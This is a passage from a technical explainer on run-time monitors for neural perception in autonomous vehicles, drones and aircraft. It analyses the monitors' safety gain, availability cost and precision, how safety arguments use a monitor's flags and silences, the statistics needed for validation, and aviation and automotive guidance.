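The monitor detects errors well, flagging 76% of them, and 74% of its flags are correct (first row). But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's availability by 80% (second row). Without the monitor, 15% of the 53 simulations, or 8, ended in an accident, so it prevented about four.

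The availability cost is so high because the car doesn't start again after braking, so one flag near the start of a simulation loses all the remaining frames. Even a monitor that flagged each frame independently with probability 0.1% would have a 20% chance of stopping the car within 220 frames. Braking because of an error that would not have led to an accident counts as a success in the first row but as lost driving in the second. The researchers deliberately degraded the images, so the 80% does not describe ordinary driving.

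A false flag can itself be dangerous for a drone making an emergency landing. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) introduced the system that Guerin and colleagues use as their example. When the drone loses track of its position, a network labels each pixel of a camera image as road, building, tree and so on, and the system looks for landing areas without roads or buildings. The monitor, which again doesn't compare activations with a training record, re-examines each candidate area at a higher resolution and rejects it if any pixel looks unsafe. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

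When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitor on whether it rejected unsafe candidate landing places, it had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195. When they instead scored the landing place the drone finally chose, the figures were 0.108 and 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. The Safety Gain can even be negative if the monitor rejects a good landing place and leaves the drone without a safe alternative.

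The counting form can't represent this harm, because its Safety Gain never falls below zero. A small extension shows when it matters. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction does one unit of harm, and that the system's response to a flag does g units, whether or not the flag was justified. The net benefit of the monitor is then

Safety Gain − g × (Safety Gain + Availability Cost),

which is positive only if g is smaller than the flag precision. With a precision of 38%, for example, the response must be less than 38% as harmful as acting on an error. A brief slowdown on an empty road easily meets that condition, but a parachute descent over a city may not.

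### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues use the counting form to evaluate a runway detector with three monitors in series. The first, an ODD monitor, checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the limits of a normal approach. The second is the image monitor described earlier, which checks four simple properties of the image. Both can reject an image before the network processes it. The box monitor comes last because it reads the network's activations from the layer just before the output.

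The network is a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. Each of the 2,212 unaltered test images contains exactly one runway. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a rectangle that doesn't match it closely enough, which happened in 20.2% of the images. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Flag precision | Error rate among accepted images |
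|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD + image | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
| ODD + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| image + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| all three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

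The box monitor caught 4.0 of the 20.2 percentage points of errors and wrongly rejected 6.6% of all images. The other two monitors each caught about as many errors but rejected more than twice as many correct predictions, and their precision was barely above the base rate. The ODD monitor's precision was low partly because it is meant to reject images taken outside the approach limits, and the network was nearly as accurate on those as on the rest.

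Gains from combined monitors nearly add up whenever each monitor catches only a small share of the errors, even if the errors it catches are random. Dario and colleagues report combined gains close to the sum of the individual gains and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. For all three monitors, the individual gains sum to 0.127, and the measured combined gain is 0.097. If each monitor had caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the combined gain would have been slightly higher, at 0.102.

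A stricter test of a monitor is to measure what it adds to the others. Adding the image monitor to the other two rejects another 13% of the images, and about 18% of those are errors. The error rate is the same among all the images the other two had accepted, so on unaltered images the image monitor works no better than rejecting 13% of them at random.

With all three monitors, the system rejects 41% of the images and halves the Residual Hazard, but the error rate among the images it accepts falls only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The benefit depends on what the aircraft does after a rejection. If it relies on another instrument for that moment, it acts on about half as many wrong detections as before. If it waits for the next accepted image, the detections it uses will be wrong almost as often as without monitors.

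The experiment doesn't simulate a landing, so it can't show which of these is closer to the truth. It also treats the images as independent. A real approach produces a sequence of similar images, so a monitor that rejects one may well reject the next. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is too low for a safety-critical system.

The image monitor has a much higher Safety Gain on corrupted images. The table shows the results for the strongest level of each corruption, with precision again calculated from the published figures.

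| Corruption | Network wrong | Images flagged by box monitor | Its precision | Images flagged by image monitor | Its precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brightness | 60.5% | 30% | 68% | 100% | 60.5% |
| defocus blur | 61.6% | 28% | 46% | 100% | 61.6% |
| fog | 29.3% | 17% | 47% | 95% | 30% |
| frosted blur | 40.7% | 19% | 44% | 72% | 40% |
| Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 13% | 36% | 100% | 81.6% |

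The image monitor rejects every image under three of the five corruptions, which reduces the Residual Hazard to zero, as switching off the network would. Dario and colleagues consider that acceptable because such conditions are rare in practice. Rejecting everything is reasonable if the aircraft has another way to land, but it depends on the corruption changing one of the four properties that the monitor measures. Medium frosted blur evidently doesn't change them enough. It raised the network's error rate to 38.6%, nearly double the rate on unaltered images, but the monitor flagged 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without the blur.

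The box monitor does better than chance under fog and increased brightness. But in 5 of the 15 corrupted test sets, including all three levels of noise, its precision is below the base rate of errors. Under the strongest noise, the network misclassified 36% of the images the monitor flagged and 89% of those it accepted.

### Objects the network never detects

Dario and colleagues attribute the box monitor's weakness on corrupted images to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. They don't test the more specific explanation suggested earlier, that the monitor has no activations to check when the network draws no rectangle.

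The published results allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. On the unaltered images, the network found 78.1% of the 2,212 runways, or about 1,728. Since 86.9% of its rectangles were correct, it drew about 1,988 in total, so at least 224 images must have had no rectangle. That is about half of the 447 or so errors, and the box monitor could not have caught any of them. The estimate is rough because the published figures don't quite agree. A detection rate of 78.1% implies 484 missed runways, more than the total number of errors.

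If the estimate is about right, the monitor caught roughly 40% of the errors it could check, rather than the 20% in the overall figures. Heavy noise would increase the number of images without a rectangle. It also makes the activations unusual when the network does find the runway, so the monitor flags more correct predictions. Together, these effects would explain why the monitor flags a larger share of correct predictions than of errors. To confirm this, researchers would need to report missed runways and misplaced rectangles separately.

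A landing system can treat any image without a detection as a failure, because its operational design domain requires the runway to be fully visible. By the estimate above, adding this rule to the box monitor would raise error recall on the unaltered images from 20% to about 70%, and flag precision from 38% to nearly 70%. The rule would not work for pedestrian detection in a car, because a road without pedestrians is normal.

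The network may also have missed some runways because of its confidence threshold. It reports only rectangles with a confidence above 0.695, so it may have detected some of the missing runways without reporting them. Lowering the threshold would give the box monitor more rectangles to check, but it would also let through more false ones.

Box monitors are better suited to the opposite mistake, in which a detector reports an object that isn't there. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where an unfamiliar object leads the network to draw a rectangle for a class it was trained on. Every such error produces a rectangle, so the monitor has activations to compare. Missed objects are harder to trace to one place in the network. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identifies five separate mechanisms inside common detectors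 that can cause them.

The learned monitors for missed objects discussed earlier, by Keser and Knoll and by Yatbaz and colleagues, avoid the problem by reading activations for the whole scene instead of for each detection. Another option is to check the detector's output over time. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) tests a monitor that looks for implausible labels, positions and changes between frames. In one test, with 112 "object loss" errors introduced into correctly labelled data, the monitor found 109 and raised 10 false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* develops the approach further. Comparing frames can reveal that an object has disappeared, but it is little help if the detector never found the object.

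### Tests in which the monitor can brake

Few recent studies connect an activation monitor to a vehicle's or robot's behaviour and count the collisions. *From Connection Loss to Collision* (2026) comes close. It examines a controller modelled on the wiring of a fly's brain. A fixed upper limit on the network's activity, similar to the upper bound in a box monitor, gave no warning before any of the 17 collisions. The study is small, and its results apply only to the limits it tested.

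A monitor trained on collisions did much better. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xiong, Liu and colleagues attached one to UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. The monitor reads the vectors from which UniAD computes its own path and the paths of other road users. It learns from labelled examples which plans would lead to a collision, so it doesn't measure familiarity. *EvoEye* (2026) also trains a driving monitor to predict imminent collisions instead of perception errors.

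Xiong and colleagues tested their monitor in a simulator that recreates dangerous situations from real driving footage. At the first alarm, the car braked to a standstill. Over 1,000 simulations for each setup, the collision rates were:

| Type of situation | No monitor | Monitor reading activations | Activations and predicted paths | Rule using predicted paths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stationary obstacle | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
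| oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

The rule in the last column brakes if the paths that UniAD predicts for other road users come too close to the car's own, so it needs no access to activations. It achieved most of the reduction in collisions, and it did better than the activation-only monitor for stationary obstacles and vehicles from the side. The activations made the biggest difference with oncoming vehicles, where the rule hardly helped.

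All of these situations were dangerous by design, so the simulations can't show how often the car would brake for no reason. To measure false alarms, Xiong and colleagues used recordings of ordinary driving and four different planning networks. They counted an episode as dangerous if the planned path came within a metre of another road user. At one false alarm every two minutes, the version that also used predicted paths detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a rate that drivers might tolerate, such as one false alarm per hour.

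Between 11% and 21% of the collisions in the recordings involved an object that the planner had not detected. The monitor that read only activations still rated most of the plans in these cases as riskier than normal driving, perhaps because the vector for the car's own path contains some trace of the object. But for all four planners, with the threshold set to flag 10% of the safe plans, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of collisions with detected objects.

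## What a flag or a silence supports in a safety argument

A safety argument is a structured, evidence-based case that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If the system includes an activation monitor, the designer has to decide what each flag and each silence contributes to that case.

A hypothetical network receives 10,000 inputs. Of these, 9,900 come from its domain, meaning the conditions in which its developers trained and tested it, and 100 come from outside. The network is wrong on 1% of the inputs from inside the domain and 50% of those from outside. Its monitor flags 90% of the inputs from outside. Inside the domain, it flags 16% of the wrong predictions and 2% of the right ones.

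| Input and prediction | Number | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside the domain, wrong | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| outside the domain, right | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| inside the domain, wrong | 99 | 16 | 83 |
| inside the domain, right | 9,801 | 196 | 9,605 |
| total | 10,000 | 302 | 9,698 |

### Two chains of claims

A designer has to support four claims to conclude from a flag that a vehicle is in danger. The last column shows the number of flags in the example, out of 302, for which each claim is true.

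| Claim after a flag | Evidence it needs | True for |
|---|---|---|
| The activation is outside the stored set | a monitor that works as designed | 302 |
| The input departs from the training data | flag rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and how common unfamiliar inputs are | 90 (30%) |
| The prediction is wrong | labelled errors from conditions like those in operation | 61 (20%) |
| The situation is hazardous | an analysis of what the vehicle does with the prediction | depends on the vehicle |

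Only the first claim follows from the monitor's construction. The robust monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* also guarantees a narrow version of the second, because its flag proves that no training input lies within a set distance of the flagged input.

The third claim doesn't depend on the second, because 16 of the 61 wrong predictions are on inputs inside the domain. A designer who wants to claim that flagged predictions are often wrong can therefore test that without first showing that the inputs are novel.

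The fourth claim is the hardest to support with an activation. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not collide with a person. Engineers can express this requirement as a rule that compares the robot's braking distance with its distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. Breaking that rule is itself a hazard. No such rule exists for the value of a neuron, and Dario and colleagues consider rules about neuron values uninformative about the safety of the whole system.

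Silence leads to a similar chain, with 9,698 accepted inputs.

| Claim after silence | Evidence it needs | True for |
|---|---|---|
| The activation is inside the stored set | a monitor that works as designed | 9,698 |
| The input is familiar | the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts, and how common they are | 9,688 (99.9%) |
| The prediction is right | labelled predictions that the monitor accepted | 9,610 (99.1%) |
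| It is safe to act | an analysis of the vehicle, including what happens when the network detects nothing | depends on the vehicle |

These percentages are high mainly because the network is accurate and unfamiliar inputs are rare. Across all inputs, flagged or not, 99% are familiar and the network classifies 98.5% correctly.

### The monitor as a check on an assumption

The best argument for novelty monitoring starts from evidence that developers gather before deployment. They test the network in a stated domain and find that errors are rare there, or they prove that certain errors can't occur. That evidence applies only while the inputs stay in the domain, and the monitor checks whether they do. The argument doesn't depend on flagged predictions being wrong.

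When the monitor is silent, the offline evidence still supports the prediction, subject to the error rate found in testing, but a flag means that this evidence no longer applies to that prediction. Similarly, if engineers have tested a crane with loads of up to ten tonnes, a gauge reading of eleven doesn't prove that the crane will collapse, but the operator can no longer rely on their tests.

The monitor lowers the worst-case error rate. Suppose the developers know that the network gets 1% of inputs inside the domain wrong but don't know how it behaves outside, so they count every outside input as an error. Without the monitor, the network could make 99 + 100 = 199 errors on 10,000 inputs, or 1.99%. With it, only 10 of the outside inputs get through, so there are at most 99 + 10 = 109 errors among 9,698 accepted inputs, or 1.12%.

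This calculation assumes the monitor catches no errors inside the domain. It also depends on what share of outside inputs the monitor accepts, which is hard to know for objects that nobody thought to collect. If the monitor flagged 50% of outside inputs instead of 90%, the ceiling would be 1.53%.

The argument is stronger when it rests on a proof than on a test. A proof such as the steering result described earlier covers every activation within the recorded ranges, whereas a test's error rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs. Suppose 90% of the test inputs were easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% were hard, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall error rate is then 1%. If the vehicle moves to a city where 40% of inputs are hard, it rises to 2.5%. The monitor may flag no more inputs than before, because each input may still be familiar and a check on single activations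 can't detect a change in the mix.

### When the abstraction doesn't match the domain

The argument also requires the monitor's stored set to correspond to the domain in which the developers gathered their evidence. Developers usually describe that domain in words and measurements, such as daylight, dry roads or a range of distances from a runway, whereas the stored set consists of activation values. The procedure for constructing a box does not ensure that it corresponds to the described domain.

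Dario and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between the operational design domain (ODD) and the training distribution, since in theory either can contain inputs that the other lacks. They justify their simplified picture, which places the training distribution inside the ODD, by citing safety authorities' advice to collect training data that represent the ODD. A particular dataset may not represent the ODD well.

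The mismatch can cause both false alarms and missed warnings. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* attributes the false alarms on its race track to training data that sampled the ODD at only finitely many points. The data were sufficient to train the network but not to build a reliable monitor. A network may also discard information about conditions that don't affect its classes, so the monitor may accept images taken at dusk even if all the tests took place at noon.

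Developers therefore can't assume that the offline error rate applies to accepted inputs. In the example, the error rate inside the domain falls from 1% to 0.86% once the monitor removes the predictions it flags, because it flags a larger share of errors than of correct predictions. In heavy noise, the runway monitor flagged a larger share of correct predictions than of errors, which raised the error rate.

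Measuring the new rate takes little work if the labelled test set already exists. The developers run the monitor on it and count the errors among the accepted predictions. In effect, they redefine the domain as the set of inputs the monitor accepts, which removes the mismatch for data like the test set. They still need to repeat the measurement for fog, a new camera and any other change the system is supposed to handle.

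### Undetected errors inside and outside the domain

The errors that remain after monitoring come from two places. Let s be the share of inputs from outside the domain. Write e_out and e_in for the network's error rates outside and inside it, and r_out and r_in for the shares of those errors that the monitor flags. The share of all inputs that end in an undetected error is then

u = s × e_out × (1 − r_out) + (1 − s) × e_in × (1 − r_in).

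For the example, this is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.05% + 0.83% = 0.88%.

About 94% of the undetected errors are therefore on inputs from inside the domain, even though the network is 50 times as likely to be wrong on inputs from outside it. Changing one figure at a time shows where improvement is possible.

| Change to the example | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| none | 0.88% |
| the monitor flags all errors outside the domain | 0.83% |
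| the monitor flags 32% of errors inside the domain instead of 16% | 0.72% |
| the network's error rate inside the domain falls to 0.5% | 0.47% |
| 10% of inputs come from outside the domain instead of 1% | 1.26% |

Perfect novelty detection would barely help this system. A better network would help far more, as would a monitor that caught more ordinary mistakes.

The balance reverses for a very accurate network. If its error rate inside the domain were 0.01%, the system's overall error rate would be 0.51% without the monitor and 0.06% with it, and 86% of the remaining errors would be on inputs from outside the domain. The argument about checking an assumption is strongest in this case, because the offline evidence is already very good.

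### Why separate test results can't simply be multiplied

If a network's error rate and the share of errors its monitor misses are measured in separate tests, multiplying them can give the wrong rate of undetected errors. *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) shows why for systems in which one component does the work and a second, the checker, looks for its mistakes. Engineers had long been wary of assuming that two versions of a program fail independently, but they trusted checkers more readily because a checker is usually simpler and does a different job.

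Their model gives each input x a probability p(x) that the main component fails and a probability c(x) that the checker flags the failure. Averaged over the inputs in operation, the probability of an undetected failure is

mean(p) × (1 − mean(c)) − cov(p, c).

The last term is the covariance of p and c, which is negative if the checker tends to do worse where the main component fails more often. Leaving it out means assuming that p and c are uncorrelated. A hypothetical network that drives in clear weather and fog shows how much that assumption can matter.

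| Condition | Share of inputs | Network wrong | Errors flagged | Undetected errors per 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 90% | 1% | 90% | 9 |
| fog | 10% | 20% | 40% | 120 |

The network's average error rate is 2.9%. If the developers weight the monitor's recall by how often each condition occurs, they get 85%. Multiplying 2.9% by the remaining 15% predicts about 44 undetected errors per 10,000 inputs, but the actual number is 129. The correct weights are each condition's share of the errors. Most errors happen in fog, so the monitor's true recall is only 56%.

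Popov and Strigini point out that the covariance can also be positive, in which case multiplying overestimates the danger. The product is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound.

Shared failures are a greater concern for an activation monitor than for a separate checker because the monitor reads features that the network has computed. If fog makes a cyclist's activations resemble a pedestrian's, the network gives the wrong answer and the monitor does not flag the input. The same fog can also push activations outside the boxes, so the covariance has to be measured for each condition. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, describes a similar difficulty with redundant software. It concludes that using different program versions can be expected to improve reliability, but that it remains difficult to say how reliable a particular system is.

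Popov and Strigini's model also explains when artificial errors can replace natural ones in a test. To find out how well a computer tolerates cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation with the same mix of particles. This makes faults more frequent, but there is no reason to expect it to cause different kinds of fault. Deliberately inserted programming mistakes are a weaker substitute because they may have little in common with real ones. It is similarly uncertain whether digitally blurred or fogged test images cause errors like those the network will make on the road.

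### How retraining can weaken an unchanged monitor

A monitor's recall also depends on which version of the network it checks. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in the CARLA driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). They saved a driving network at five stages of training and paired each version with the same emergency brake. The brake used its own laser sensor and no machine learning, so it shared no features with the network.

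Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. The researchers recorded each drive without the brake and replayed it with the brake enabled for the last two seconds before a crash. The table gives crashes per kilometre for the second and fifth versions, in ordinary traffic and with twice as many vehicles.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes without brake | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes with brake |
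|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| ordinary | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove better than the second, but it crashed more often when both had the brake. The additional training had mostly taught the network to avoid crashes that the brake would have prevented anyway. Averaged over all traffic conditions, the fifth version had 0.174 crashes per kilometre with the brake. Reusing the brake's success rate from the second version would have given a prediction of 0.107, 39% too low.

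These cars drove very badly, and in this set-up the brake could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, without estimating how common it is. They conclude that developers need to test the network and monitor together after every change to the network.

That applies even more to an activation monitor, because retraining changes the activations and the developers also have to rebuild the stored set. Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's test results hold only for the network and operating domain used in the test.

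### How many labelled errors a claim needs

Suppose a monitor flags every error in a test. How low can the developers then claim its miss rate to be? If the true miss rate is m, the probability that the monitor flags all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Here n is the number of errors, so an accurate network needs a very large test set to produce enough of them.

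| Claimed miss rate, at most | Errors needed, all flagged | Labelled inputs needed if the network is wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |

A single miss raises the number of errors needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. The errors also have to be independent. A camera that records ten images per second can produce 299 images of the same overlooked cyclist in half a minute, and these are closer to one independent error than to 299.

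The activation monitors described so far are far from supporting such claims. Testing a monitor with an error recall of 16% can only show how low its recall is. If it flags 16 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 9% to 25%.

Developers can estimate the rate of undetected errors by multiplying the network's error rate by the monitor's miss rate. Measuring the two rates separately saves work only if the errors come from a source that produces them more easily than ordinary operation does, such as a simulator or corrupted images. The developers then have to show that those errors are representative. If the errors come from ordinary operation, separate tests need as many inputs as a direct test. Among N labelled inputs, a network with error rate e produces about eN errors. If the monitor flags them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3/(eN), and multiplying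 by e gives 3/N. The developers get the same limit by counting undetected errors directly and finding none in N inputs.

### Matching the response to the claim

Using the monitor to collect data requires the weakest claim. In the example, a person who looks through the 302 flagged inputs finds 90 of the 100 that came from outside the domain. Without the monitor, they would have to search all 10,000. False flags only add labelling time.

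To find undetected errors, the developers also have to label some accepted inputs. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine errors.

Switching to a fallback requires more evidence. Developers have to show that the fallback would do less harm on the flagged inputs than the original predictions would, but not that those predictions are probably wrong. In the example, if all errors are equally harmful, the fallback must be wrong on fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs. Its average performance isn't enough evidence, because a second camera may fail in the same fog that caused the flag. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* instead suggests cautious manoeuvres or reduced functions, which don't rely on a second prediction.

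Human review of flags suits slow decisions. At ten images per second, the monitor in the example would raise a flag about every three seconds, too often for a driver to examine each one. Human review could work for a hospital that sends flagged scans to a specialist, provided the hospital also accounts for errors in the scans the monitor accepts.

A series of flags, unlike a single flag, can give the developers reason to check whether their offline evidence still applies. If the flag rate doubles over a month, for example, the conditions or the sensors have probably changed. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) includes reconsidering the safety case among the possible responses to a warning, along with switching to another system or restricting operation.

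### What official guidance asks for

European aviation guidance largely calls for evidence that holds within a stated domain. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". According to *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026), two objectives in EASA's machine-learning guidance, DM-08 and LM-16, concern defining and verifying that domain.

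According to *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), certification guidance requires a system in operation to supervise the environmental conditions and check that they match the training distribution. The first task needs an ODD monitor, and an activation monitor could contribute to the second. Neither task requires the system to recognise wrong predictions.

EASA's paper also suggests asking developers how they will detect data drift and performance degradation after deployment. An activation monitor can help with drift, because unfamiliar inputs tend to raise the flag rate. To detect degradation, developers need labelled predictions from operation, including some that the monitor accepted.

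These rules are still changing. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue and invited comments until 12 August. Separately, EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act.

The third issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which no human may be present. If no pilot can take over after a flag, the safety argument would need evidence for an automatic response. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough without suitable training, alerts and means of taking over.

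The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It distinguishes known from unknown scenarios and hazardous from harmless ones. A flag is evidence that a scenario may be unknown, but showing that the scenario is hazardous takes further evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 specifically addresses the safety of AI components in road vehicles.

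### A published case for a stopped car

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents an assurance case, or safety argument, that involves a run-time monitor. The hazard is that a camera-based detector fails to see a stopped car ahead. The monitor uses conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast, rather than activations, to predict whether the detector will miss an object.

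From 6,127 driving photographs, the monitor learned ten groups of conditions. It rated the detector as unreliable in two of them, and the researchers excluded those from the ODD. For the remaining eight, the case multiplies three figures:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| detector's miss rate per image | 0.232 | photographs, with an allowance for sampling error |
| chance per image of meeting a stopped car | 0.0022 | one every 500 metres, at 40 km/h and ten images per second |
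| chance that a miss causes a crash | 1 | cautious assumption |

The product is 0.00051 per image, which at ten images per second would mean a crash about every three minutes. The third figure is deliberately pessimistic. The researchers say the car loses track of an object only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more. If misses in successive images were independent, fourteen in a row would happen about once in a billion attempts. But successive images are nearly identical, so a detector that misses a car once will often miss it again. The true risk lies between these extremes, and the case doesn't establish where. Salvi and colleagues leave it to a safety expert to judge whether the result is acceptable.

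The case also assumes that another monitor detects when the car leaves the ODD. The researchers didn't build that monitor. Instead, they selected the validation images that met the ODD themselves (87% of 2,626) and tested their own monitor on those.

Hazardous misses remained in about 0.5% of these images, roughly ten times the figure calculated in the case. The photographs may show stopped cars more often than the assumed one every 500 metres, in which case the assumption doesn't describe the test data. The monitor's Safety Gain for these misses was zero, so it caught none of the roughly eleven. With so few errors, its true recall could be as high as 24%.

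According to the paper's abstract, the monitor increases safety more than its competitors do. In the results, however, it had the lowest Safety Gain of the five monitors tested, including one that raised flags at random. Its advantage was a low Availability Cost of 3% for hazardous misses, compared with 39% or more for the others. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the detector already working reliably within the ODD. If that is right, the car's safety depends mainly on staying within the ODD, and therefore on the monitor assumed in the safety case.
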